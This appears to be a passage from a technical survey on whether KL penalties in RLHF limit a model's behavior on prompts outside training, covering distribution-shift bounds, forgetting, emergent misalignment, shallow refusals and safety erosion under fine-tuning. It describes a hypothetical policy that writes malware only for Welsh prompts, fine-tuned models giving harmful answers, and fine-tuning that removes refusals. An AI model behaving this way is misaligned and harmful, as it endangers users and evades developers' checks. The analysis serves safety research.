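Suppose every training prompt is in English. A policy could answer English prompts exactly as the reference policy does and answer every Welsh prompt with malware. Its divergence from the reference is zero on every training prompt, so its penalty is zero for any β. Replacing KL with chi-squared or a ratio bound does not help, because training computes those on the same prompts.

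The reward does not rule out such policies either. If all the training prompts are in English, a policy that gives the KL-optimal answers to English prompts and writes malware in response to Welsh ones attains the highest possible penalized objective, as does every other policy with the same English answers.

Adding a few Welsh prompts to the training data helps only a little, because the penalty is averaged over all training prompts. Suppose one in 10,000 training prompts is in Welsh, and on those prompts the policy always shows a behavior that the reference policy shows once in a million responses. The divergence is 13.8 nats on each Welsh prompt, but this adds only 0.0014 nats to the average. At β = 0.1, the resulting penalty is 0.00014 units of reward.

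### When deployment changes only the mix of prompts

A guarantee is possible if D′ merely reweights D. Let w(x) = D′(x)/D(x), and suppose no prompt becomes more than W times as common, so w(x) ≤ W. Since k(x) is never negative,

E_D′[k] = E_D[w·k] ≤ W · E_D[k].

An average divergence of 2 nats in training with W = 10 therefore allows an average of 20 nats in deployment. That is too loose to limit a behavior that the reference policy produces one time in a million, because any bound above 13.8 nats lets the behavior occur every time. The reference policy can also produce the behavior ten times as often on the new mix of prompts, or once in 100,000, which lowers that threshold to 11.5 nats.

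The factor W overstates the worst case unless the policy concentrates its divergence on a few prompts. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives the exact worst case for any loss averaged separately on each input. For k(x), it is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the mean over the fraction 1/W of prompts where k(x) is largest.

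The chi-squared limit from DRO, with k(x) as the loss, depends on the spread of k(x):

E_D′[k] ≤ E_D[k] + √χ²(D′||D) · (standard deviation of k under D).

The table compares three policies that all average 2 nats on training prompts. It uses W = 10 and a chi-squared divergence of 9, the largest that W = 10 permits.

| Divergence across training prompts | Standard deviation | W bound | Exact worst case for W = 10 | Chi-squared bound |
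|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats on every prompt | 0 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponentially distributed | 2 | 20 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 20 nats on 10% of prompts, 0 on the rest | 6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Training controls only the mean, which is the same in every row. To get one of the better bounds, a developer has to estimate k(x) for each prompt from several responses. With only one response, an unusually high log-ratio might be due to chance rather than a large change in the policy on that prompt. Duchi and colleagues show that, for this reason, letting an adversary reweight individual outcomes as well as inputs makes the bound overly conservative. Repeated samples are often impossible to get in their applications, such as predicting whether a particular person will reoffend, but they are easy to get from a language model.

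Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a family of such bounds for nonnegative losses. The W bound is one extreme of the family. Another member, √((1 + χ²) · E_D[k²]), requires the second moment of k. They also show that the family is nearly tight for error rates. At a chi-squared divergence of 9, the second-moment bound exceeds the true worst case by at most about 5%, so a better proof could not improve it much without further assumptions.

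These inequalities also apply directly to a behavior's measured rate. If a behavior appears in none of 10,000 responses by the trained policy to training prompts, its rate on training prompts is at most 0.03%, as before. With W = 10, its rate in deployment is then at most 0.3%, whereas an average divergence of 2 nats gave no limit. The divergence bound is useful mainly for behaviors that nobody thought to test for.

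These results are hard to apply when W is large or unknown. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the density ratio is either bounded or known exactly. Neither assumption is safe for an AI product. If requests to operate a computer make up 0.1% of training prompts and half of deployment prompts, W is at least 500, and a kind of request that never appeared in training makes it infinite. Even when W is finite, a larger W requires more data. In the bound for new prompts from Liu and colleagues, offsetting a rise in W from 1 to 10 takes 100 times as many human comparisons.

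Even a small W leaves the developer unable to choose the best model for the new prompts. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an impossibility result by Ben-David and colleagues for learners that must choose from a fixed class of models. Without a sample of the new inputs, such a learner can fail to find a near-best model even if the correct labels stay the same and no input becomes more than twice as common.

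Limiting the divergence on each prompt, instead of the average, makes W irrelevant. If k(x) ≤ κ on every prompt in some set, then the average is at most κ for any mix of those prompts. For κ = 0.1 nats, a behavior with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model stays below 1.2% under the policy. But if 2% of deployment prompts fall outside the set, the limit rises to about 3.2%, because the policy might show the behavior on all of them. The bound in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) likewise has a separate term for inputs outside the training distribution's support. Training can enforce the limit only on prompts it samples, but a method that runs at deployment, such as the consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues, can act on every prompt.

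### Two balls in one bound

Prompt shift and output shift can be combined by treating a prompt and its response as a single outcome. In deployment, the pair (x, y) has probability D′(x)π(y|x). The natural comparison is D(x)π0(y|x), the reference policy on training prompts, which developers can sample. The logarithm of the ratio splits into log(D′/D) and log(π/π0), and averaging over deployment gives the chain rule

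total KL = KL(D′||D) + E_D′[k].

If the prompts lie in a KL ball of radius ρ around D, and the responses to each prompt lie in a KL ball of radius κ around the reference policy's, the total KL divergence over prompts and responses is at most ρ + κ. The two-outcome calculation then bounds the rate of any behavior in deployment, given only this total and the reference policy's rate q on training prompts. If both radii are 1 nat, a behavior with q of one in a million can occur at most 18% of the time in deployment, compared with 9.5% if the prompts do not change.

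If training controls only the average divergence, the developer also needs to know W. The prompt term is then at most log W, and the response term is at most W times the training average. A tighter method treats the two effects separately. It raises the behavior's reference rate from q to Wq and multiplies the average divergence by W. The table starts from an average divergence of only 0.1 nats and a q of one in a million.

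| W | Total KL from the chain rule | Limit from the chain rule | Limit from the tighter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 28% | 12% |
| 100 | 14.6 | no limit | no limit |

The chain rule also extends the KL certificate for the true reward. With δ again as the proxy's overestimate, the mean true reward in deployment is at least

(mean proxy reward in deployment) − β · E_D′[k] − β · KL(D′||D) − β log E[exp(δ/β)],

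where the last expectation is over training prompts and the reference policy's responses. At β = 0.1, a prompt shift of 1 nat lowers the floor by only 0.1. Given a sample of deployment prompts, a developer can estimate the first two terms without any human labels. The third requires knowing how probable each prompt was in training, and the fourth requires true rewards.

The combined bound on behavior needs all of the following assumptions:

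- Every kind of prompt in deployment has some probability under D.
- The developer knows a valid limit on the prompt shift, either ρ or W.
- The limit κ holds on every prompt that deployment can contain, or else the average holds over D itself and not just over the prompts that training happened to sample.
- The divergence is the exact KL over whole responses from the trained policy, not a per-token average or a clipped estimate.
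- The reference policy gives some probability to every response that the trained policy can give.
- The value of q is the reference policy's true rate over D, or an upper bound on it.
- Whether a response counts as the behavior depends only on the prompt and the response. The same piece of code might be harmless in one month and a working exploit in the next.
- The policy does not influence which prompts arrive. In a conversation, each reply shapes the user's next message, so D′ changes with the policy.

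A developer can check some of these by sampling. The first two concern future users, so measurements on training prompts cannot establish them.

### What shared parameters carry to new prompts

The malware policy is a valid counterexample, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce it from a harmless model. A network uses the same parameters for English and Welsh, so training on one changes its answers in the other. Many policies score equally well on the objective, and the network and the training algorithm determine which one training produces.

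In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) study a precise version of this problem, in which a controller must bring a linear system to rest from various starting states. If the training states leave some directions uncovered and the training objective does not penalize control effort, infinitely many controllers are optimal in training, and they differ arbitrarily in the uncovered directions. Gradient training generalizes to those directions only to the extent that the system moves into them from the training states. Razin and colleagues prove that there is no generalization if the system never moves into them, and they construct another system in which generalization is perfect. A chatbot that answers single prompts never moves from one prompt to another during training, so any transfer must come through its parameters.

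Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives how one small training step changes the next-token probabilities on any other prompt. Each training response contributes approximately the product of

- its reward minus the KL penalty,
- the direction that makes its sampled tokens more likely,
- a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a parameter change that affects one text also affects another.

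In Tomihari's formula, the penalty appears only in the first factor, which is evaluated on training prompts. The kernel determines how that factor affects the new prompt, and no term in the formula measures the divergence there.

Part of the kernel is the similarity between the network's internal features for the two texts. Tomihari found that this similarity is high even for different samples. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, it averaged 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, although it fell as low as 0.04 for some pairs in Qwen. If the similarity is never negative, this part of the kernel favors a rewarded token over all others on any new prompt. Some transfer to new prompts is therefore normal, but its size and direction vary because the other part of the kernel can counteract this effect.

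A change learned in training can also grow larger on new prompts. Suppose the log-odds of a one-in-a-million behavior depend on one internal feature, such as how urgent a request sounds, which has strength 1 on all training prompts. Training raises the log-odds by 3 for each unit of the feature. On training prompts, the behavior's probability rises to 0.002% and the divergence is 0.00004 nats, so the penalty is practically zero. On a new kind of prompt where the feature has strength 5, the log-odds rise by 15, the behavior's probability is 77%, and the divergence is 10 nats. This can happen without a hidden trigger.

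The kernel might make such effects predictable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel's direction hardly changes during fine-tuning, with a similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99 in one example. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the distance between a fine-tuned model and a linear approximation based on the kernel. A developer with a sample of new prompts could therefore estimate in advance how training would affect the model's outputs on them. The developer could also use the same sample to measure the divergence directly after training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) measured it on biology questions for a model trained on mathematics, but the measurements did not explain the differences in performance between training methods.

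Another approach is to penalize changes in the response when the prompt changes slightly. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) does this with a per-token KL between the responses to a perturbed prompt and to the original. It describes the penalty as a surrogate for sequence-level robustness, not a formal certificate, and leaves open whether reducing it also reduces the divergence between final answers. Such a penalty constrains responses only to prompts that resemble the perturbed ones used in training.

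### Generalization theory for RLHF

Theorists have tried to prove that good results on sampled training prompts carry over to other prompts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between the learned policy's penalized objective and the best attainable value shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n training prompts. The proof assumes that the true reward is known on the training prompts and is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the policy has the corresponding KL-optimal form. The gap followed this rate in simulations with 24 and 32 features.

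The proof by Li and colleagues assumes what they call feature coverage. For every prompt and response, the features must lie almost entirely within the directions that the training prompts explore, and the remainder must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. Under this assumption, the learned policy is close to optimal on every prompt, including new ones. But the assumption excludes the malware example, because a feature that is active only on Welsh prompts lies outside the explored directions. A developer who relies on the theorem must therefore establish separately that coverage holds. Li and colleagues also warn that developers who apply the guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified model could underestimate alignment errors.

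A broader analysis, with a learned reward and no linear features, comes from Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They bound the difference between the score a developer computes and the quantity the developer wants. The computed score averages the proxy reward minus β · log(π/π0) over n prompts with K sampled responses each. It clips each log-ratio to between −τ and τ, so that a few extreme samples do not dominate. The desired quantity is the mean true reward minus β times the exact KL, over the whole distribution of prompts. For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most the sum of three terms, except with probability α:

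- **Sampling:** (1 + 2βτ) · (√(log(4/α)/(2n)) + √(log(4/α)/(2nK))).
- **Reward error:** C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, where C = √(1 + χ²) and χ² compares the policy's prompt–response pairs with that distribution.
- **Clipping:** β times the average amount by which clipping changes the log-ratio.

With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and α = 5%, the sampling term is 0.067. This value holds only if the developer fixes the policy before drawing the evaluation prompts. A second theorem covers policies chosen using the evaluation data, but its sampling term is larger. Choosing the best of 100 saved versions of the model raises the term to 0.10.

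The reward term is much harder to keep small. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1, the term reaches 1, the full range of the reward, when C = 10. Since log(1 + χ²) is at least the KL between the same distributions, the bound at that error is vacuous whenever the total KL of prompts and responses exceeds 4.6 nats. Tang and colleagues assume that χ² is finite and that the reward model's error is bounded, but they acknowledge that this error usually cannot be determined from preference labels.

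The clipping term does not shrink with more data, so Tang and colleagues derive a threshold that balances it against sampling noise. In the example above, their rule clips about the most extreme 4.4% of log-ratios, which is reasonable for estimating the objective but risky for monitoring divergence. In the earlier example, where training raised a behavior's probability from one in a million to 1%, the rule sets τ at about 0.01. The clipped estimate of the KL is then −0.01 nats instead of 0.08, so it no longer reveals the behavior, even though the objective is off by only 0.009.

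They also advise developers to spend a sampling budget on one response to each of as many prompts as possible, if every response costs the same. Under their bound, extra responses per prompt cannot make up for too few prompts. This is good advice for estimating an average, but it conflicts with the repeated sampling needed to find the prompts on which the policy has moved furthest.

Tang and colleagues treat prompt shift as a difference between the prompts used to collect preference data and those used to evaluate the policy. They show that C is at most a prompt factor times a policy factor. The prompt factor is √(1 + χ²) for the two prompt distributions, and the policy factor is the largest value of √(1 + χ²) between the policy and the reference on any prompt. This is a chi-squared version of the two-ball bound, with the factors multiplied instead of added. If the prompt shift has a chi-squared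 divergence of 9, a reward error of 0.1 can grow to as much as 0.32, even if the policy is identical to the reference. If the policy also has a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference on every prompt, the policy factor is at least 2.7 and the bound is at least 0.86.

The sampling term, however, assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the distribution the developer cares about. If they come from the training distribution, the theorem covers only new prompts of the same kinds in the same proportions. To cover deployment, the developer needs a sample of deployment prompts, and the preference data must already include some prompts of every kind that appears in deployment.

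## What experiments show outside the training prompts

A model uses the same parameters on every prompt, so its divergence on the training prompts might predict its behavior on other prompts, even though it does not bound that behavior. Researchers test this by measuring divergence on one set of prompts and behavior on another. The strongest correlation so far comes from studies of forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while it learns a new one.

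### Forgetting old skills

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small open-weight language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on math, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering skills such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged the old skills much less than supervised fine-tuning did. On math, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in the old skills.

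The best predictor found for the damage across training methods was the mean of KL(π0||π) over prompts from the new task. The reference penalty uses the opposite direction, KL(π||π0).

To compare many possible predictors of forgetting, they used a much smaller problem. They trained a three-layer network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a quadratic curve in each quantity.

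| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0\|\|π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π\|\|π0) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by their effect on old-task outputs | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (L2 distance) | 0.55 |
| Change in weights (L1 distance) | 0.34 |

The R² of 0.96 comes from a toy network. For the language models, R² was 0.71, which means the typical error in predicting a model's forgetting is still 54% of the spread in forgetting between models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

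These models differed in many ways besides their KL, so the correlation alone cannot show that KL causes forgetting. An experiment with chosen training labels tests this more directly. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives 60% to "4", 19% to "8", 1% to "0" and 20% to "9", which is the only wrong answer of the four. The closest fully correct distribution drops "9" and multiplies the other probabilities by 1.25, which gives a KL(π||π0) of 0.22 nats. Always answering "0" is just as correct, but its KL is 4.6 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on the closest correct labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This supports the KL explanation, although the closest labels also resemble the network's old answers in every other respect.

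Another experiment compared four methods on the chemistry questions to test which feature of reinforcement learning keeps the KL small. GRPO learned from the model's own current samples, as did a simpler method that imitates only the correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO learned from fixed answers, and SimPO also trained against wrong answers from another model. With both methods that used its own samples, the model forgot less and reached the same accuracy at a smaller KL. Training against wrong answers made little difference.

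Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for a reward of 0 or 1, idealized policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL(π||π0). The proof requires a convex set of policies, and the policies a language model can represent don't form one. Their best predictor of forgetting is also the opposite divergence, KL(π0||π), which is infinite for any fully correct policy if the starting model π0 is ever wrong.

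The mismatch matters less below 100% accuracy, because one policy then minimizes KL in both directions. That policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and of every incorrect answer by another, which follows from the same three-term split that applies to rare behaviors. For a model that improves from 20% to 90% accuracy, the minimum is 1.15 nats for KL(π||π0) and 1.36 for KL(π0||π). *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) uses this closest policy as a standard for judging self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions made with extra information. It assumes, but does not test, the link between KL and forgetting.

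### Later tests of the link

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker and less regular relationship between divergence and forgetting. GRPO again produced smaller divergences and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across all the paper's models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL(π0||π) and the loss of other skills was 0.52, so a linear fit on KL would explain only 27% of the variation. In some comparisons between two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger KL caused no more forgetting than the other.

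*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the link between KL and forgetting in two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, that were learning new facts. It measured per-token KL on the training data and forgetting on instruction following and math. On one dataset, models with a larger KL had forgotten moderately more. On the other, a biomedical dataset, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six trained models, so it must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The negative correlations are therefore a failure to replicate the link, not strong evidence of the opposite.

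*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a more direct exception. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old skill than the supervised model, even though the reinforcement-learning model's outputs had diverged further from the original model's. The supervised model had reorganized more of the internal circuit that performed the old task. Measuring output divergence on one task can fail to reveal this kind of damage, because two models can give similar answers on that task while computing them differently.

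The explanation based on the model's own samples also has exceptions. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions. When the objective was forward KL, lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting at similar accuracy and mattered more than whose samples the model learned from. A lower learning rate may work by keeping the model closer to its starting point, so this finding counts against the explanation more than against the correlation. *iSDFT* (2026) cites other work in which training on a model's own samples increased both forgetting and drift.

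Performance outside the training prompts may depend heavily on how well the training answers suit the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model both imitated solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and the Gemma model forgot far more broadly. On a difficult science benchmark outside the training domain, the imitation-trained Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

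In theory, the direction of KL also affects forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents old and new behavior as two separate peaks of one output distribution. Fitting the model to new data alone by minimizing KL(data||model) drives the weight of the old peak to zero, while minimizing KL(model||target) keeps the old peak if the target includes it. A reference policy can supply such a target for the training prompts, but old skills usually involve other prompts.

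Most of these studies measured loss of ability, but a model can keep its abilities while losing its safety training. *CFA* (2026) tested safety directly and found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 98.3% of harmful prompts both before and after GRPO on grade-school math. Reinforcement learning on four text-only models also moved average scores on other benchmarks by less than one point, although one benchmark fell by 7.2%. These results are reassuring for training on narrow, harmless tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, but training on bad examples can change a model far more widely.

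### Emergent misalignment with a KL term

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a demanding test for a reference penalty because the harm appears on prompts not used in training.

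Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, ran this test on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used four datasets of subtly harmful answers, on code, law, medicine and security, and trained on 5,400 examples from each. The training loss was the usual imitation loss plus λ times the KL divergence from the original model, computed only on the narrow training data. To measure broad misalignment, they sampled answers to 24 open-ended prompts (eight questions in three formats each). GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

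The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with λ = 0.1 for the KL term. The last two columns use held-out questions from the training domain.

| Model and training data | General, no KL | General, KL | In domain, no KL | In domain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| 7B, law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| 7B, medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| 7B, security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |
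| 32B, code | 4.2 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 23.2 |
| 32B, law | 40.8 | 5.8 | 31.3 | 7.7 |
| 32B, medicine | 35.4 | 2.5 | 64.3 | 37.7 |
| 32B, security | 40.8 | 2.9 | 25.3 | 6.3 |

In these networks, a KL term on the narrow data reduced misalignment on general questions by at least 86% in every case, though no bound guarantees this effect on prompts outside that data.

Misalignment fell proportionally more on the general questions than in the training domain, though part of the reduction may have occurred because the penalized models learned less of everything. The difference is clearest on the medical data with the weaker penalty, λ = 0.03. The 7B model gave harmful medical answers as often as it did without the penalty (52.5% of the time), but its misalignment on general questions fell from 19.8% to 10.3%. Eliminating the general misalignment required λ = 0.3, which also reduced the rate of harmful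 medical answers to 6.6%.

The study relates misalignment to penalty strength rather than to measured divergence on either set of prompts, so it gives no curve like the one for forgetting. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run. The KL term compares the models' predictions on the dataset's own answers, so the bounds on rare behaviors do not apply to it.

The penalty also prevented some harmless learning. In an artificial arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of the operators, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, while the penalized model stayed at 0 or 1%. But on questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer, the penalized model did slightly better than the ordinary one (44.6% against 41.6%). Reinforcement learning on grade-school math reached 90.7% without a penalty and 87.7% with β = 0.1. With β = 1 it reached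 61.3%, below the untrained model's 66.3%.

A developer can also add examples of good behavior on general prompts. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in such examples at a rate of 5%, choosing ones to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. In the 7B model, general misalignment fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model still learned the narrow task fully. In the 32B model, the KL term led to fewer misaligned answers to general questions than the added examples did, with 2.5% against 7.9% after training on medicine and 2.9% against 5.7% after training on security, but it reduced learning of the narrow task much more. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods that use a limited amount of alignment data and found a consistent trade-off between new capabilities and alignment.

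The protection may not last after the penalty is removed. According to Kaczér and colleagues, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that a little training without the penalty lets the misalignment generalize again. The paper's explanation is that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the parameters than misalignment in one domain, and is more stable. If so, the penalty blocks the easier, general solution while it is active but does not make the narrow solution easier.

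### Refusals and the first few tokens

The average KL per token can be small even when the change is large at the few tokens that determine whether a model refuses. Qi and colleagues (2024) called safety alignment "shallow" because it tends to be concentrated in these tokens, at the start of the output.

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used safe answers to harmful requests to find the 50 tokens whose probability was highest in the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B relative to its base version. The list includes "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens in the base version cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had almost no effect. The test used only harmful requests, so it does not measure how many harmless requests the model would refuse if these tokens'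 scores were raised.

They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. They report that a weak uniform KL term failed to preserve refusals, while a strong one prevented the model from learning its task. Their alternative compares the two models only on the 50 tokens, giving more weight to those most associated with safety.

The next table shows the effect of each change when the ordinary task was sorting news articles by topic. The last three columns give the success rate of harmful requests on three benchmarks. Each row from the third onward adds one change to the row above.

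| Training | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No KL term | 89.9% | 83.7% | 52.0% | 95.0% |
| KL on all tokens | 89.3% | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.0% |
| KL on the 50 tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| More weight on key tokens | 89.2% | 18.9% | 23.5% | 51.5% |
| Reference partly without the prompt | 88.7% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Less of this change later in the answer | 89.1% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

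Targeting the KL term at particular tokens helped, but the largest gain came from changing the reference, whose behavior, rather than the size of the divergence, limited the protection in this case. During training on a harmful example, the model being trained and the reference model both read the request and the harmful answer so far, then predict the next token. After several words of compliance, even a safety-trained reference may predict more of the harmful answer, so staying close to it there gives little protection. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in the reference model's predictions when it was given the answer without the request.

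The prompt shift in these experiments is fairly small, since training included harmful requests and the benchmarks used other harmful requests. When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning on the news task barely affected safety, raising the HarmBench success rate from 7% to 8%. The method also protected models unevenly. With 10% harmful data, the final HarmBench success rate ranged from 0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 29.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, both trained on math.

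Even a KL divergence of zero on the chosen tokens would not guarantee refusals. A KL divergence restricted to 50 tokens rescales each model's probabilities for those tokens to add up to one, so it compares only their relative probabilities. It stays at zero if fine-tuning makes each of the 50 tokens a thousand times less likely.

### Why harmless training can erode safety

Other researchers have reported weaker refusals after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation. They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers on a set of safety prompts. If the original model π0 produces exactly the ideal distribution of answers, the loss of safety in the fine-tuned model π equals the mean of KL(π0||π) over those prompts. The loss therefore depends on the divergence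 on the safety prompts, whatever the divergence on the fine-tuning prompts.

For a small parameter change Δθ, this loss is approximately ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, where the Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each direction of change. Springer and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning can't be assumed to be safe just because few directions matter for safety, since training does not move in a straight line. They are responding to the argument that such fine-tuning should rarely do damage because a random change would mostly miss those directions. If only 1,000 directions mattered in a model with a billion parameters, for example, about a millionth of the change's squared length would lie in them.

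A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how fine-tuning on one set of prompts can damage safety on others. Both parameters start at zero. Fine-tuning raises a score h = a + c·a·b on its own prompts, and safety depends only on b. At the start, changing b has no effect on h, so the first step changes only a. Once a is positive, changing b also changes h, so b begins to move. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about ct²/2. If the KL on the safety prompts is λb²/2, that KL is about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

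Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this quartic law. They assume that a few directions contain almost all of the sensitivity, that the first update nearly avoids them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them with at least strength γ. The distance moved in the sensitive directions, scaled by their sensitivity, is then at least γt²/2 − εt, minus terms of order t³, where ε bounds the first update's overlap with those directions. This bound is informative only when t is greater than 2ε/γ but small enough for the terms of order t³ not to matter.

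In the two-parameter model, divergence on the training prompts can also predict damage well without guaranteeing a limit on it. Suppose the KL on the fine-tuning prompts, K, equals h²/2. A penalty on K stops training earlier on the same path, where the KL on the safety prompts is about λc²K²/2. For a single task, K predicts the damage almost perfectly. But a second task with a c ten times as large does about 100 times as much damage at the same small K, and λ cannot be determined from measurements on the fine-tuning prompts.

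Springer and colleagues call the erosion of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but they did not measure how the path bends, because that takes too much computation for a language model. They found that a few directions dominate the sensitivity. They also calculated an overlap score for two small models fine-tuned on seven datasets. The score applies the formula ΔθᵀFΔθ to compressed versions of the matrices. When training updated all the weights, it separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but it missed one damaging set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions. It did not clearly track harm under LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

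A similar measure, the change in weights scaled by the Fisher matrix for the old task, did poorly in the toy experiment on forgetting. Its R² was 0.58, compared with 0.96 for KL on the new task. The quadratic formula is accurate only for small changes, and fine-tuning may make much larger ones.

If the relevant divergence is on safety prompts, developers can constrain the model there directly. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a set of safe answers. After each fine-tuning step, the method checks the model's loss on some of these answers and, if the loss exceeds a threshold, moves the parameters back towards the permitted region. In one experiment, the fine-tuning data was 10% harmful examples and 90% grade-school math. The success rate of harmful requests was 68.8% when the safe answers used for the constraint had little similarity to the fine-tuning data, fell to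 11.4% as the similarity increased, and rose again to 16.6% when they were nearly identical to it.

Chen and colleagues attribute the final rise to redundancy among near-duplicates, which cover only a narrow range of harmful requests. A company that offers fine-tuning can calculate this similarity for the customer's training data, which it holds, but not for the prompts that users will send later.

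## Robust optimization built into preference training

The reference penalty does not constrain the policy on new prompts. Several recent methods address this by adding distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to alignment training. They train the model against the worst distribution in a ball around the preference data, or the worst reward in a ball around the proxy reward. Most keep a reference policy in the loss, but the ball is no longer centered on it.

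### A ball around the comparisons

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* modifies DPO to account for shifts in the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels recording which response people preferred. Training minimizes the average DPO loss under the worst distribution within a given KL divergence or Wasserstein distance of the original. The resulting guarantee covers only this loss on comparisons, not the quality of the responses the policy writes.

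In the KL version, the adversary weights each comparison in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is its DPO loss. The developer chooses τ, and the radius depends on how much the losses vary. When training starts from the reference policy, every comparison has an initial loss of log 2, so the radius starts at zero. If the losses later have a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, the radius is 0.125 nats for τ = 1 and 0.5 nats for τ = 0.5. The paper's experiments on larger models used τ = 0.005 or 0.01. At τ = 0.005, a comparison gets about 22,000 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower, so training concentrates on the few comparisons with the highest losses.

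The Wasserstein adversary can also alter a comparison slightly. Searching for the worst alteration is impractical, so the method penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast small alterations raise the loss. Tokens are discrete, so the code uses the gradient with respect to their embeddings. The theorem behind this approximation requires the radius to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so the theorem covers sampling error but not a fixed shift. In practice, the developer tunes the penalty's strength, which no longer corresponds to a known radius.

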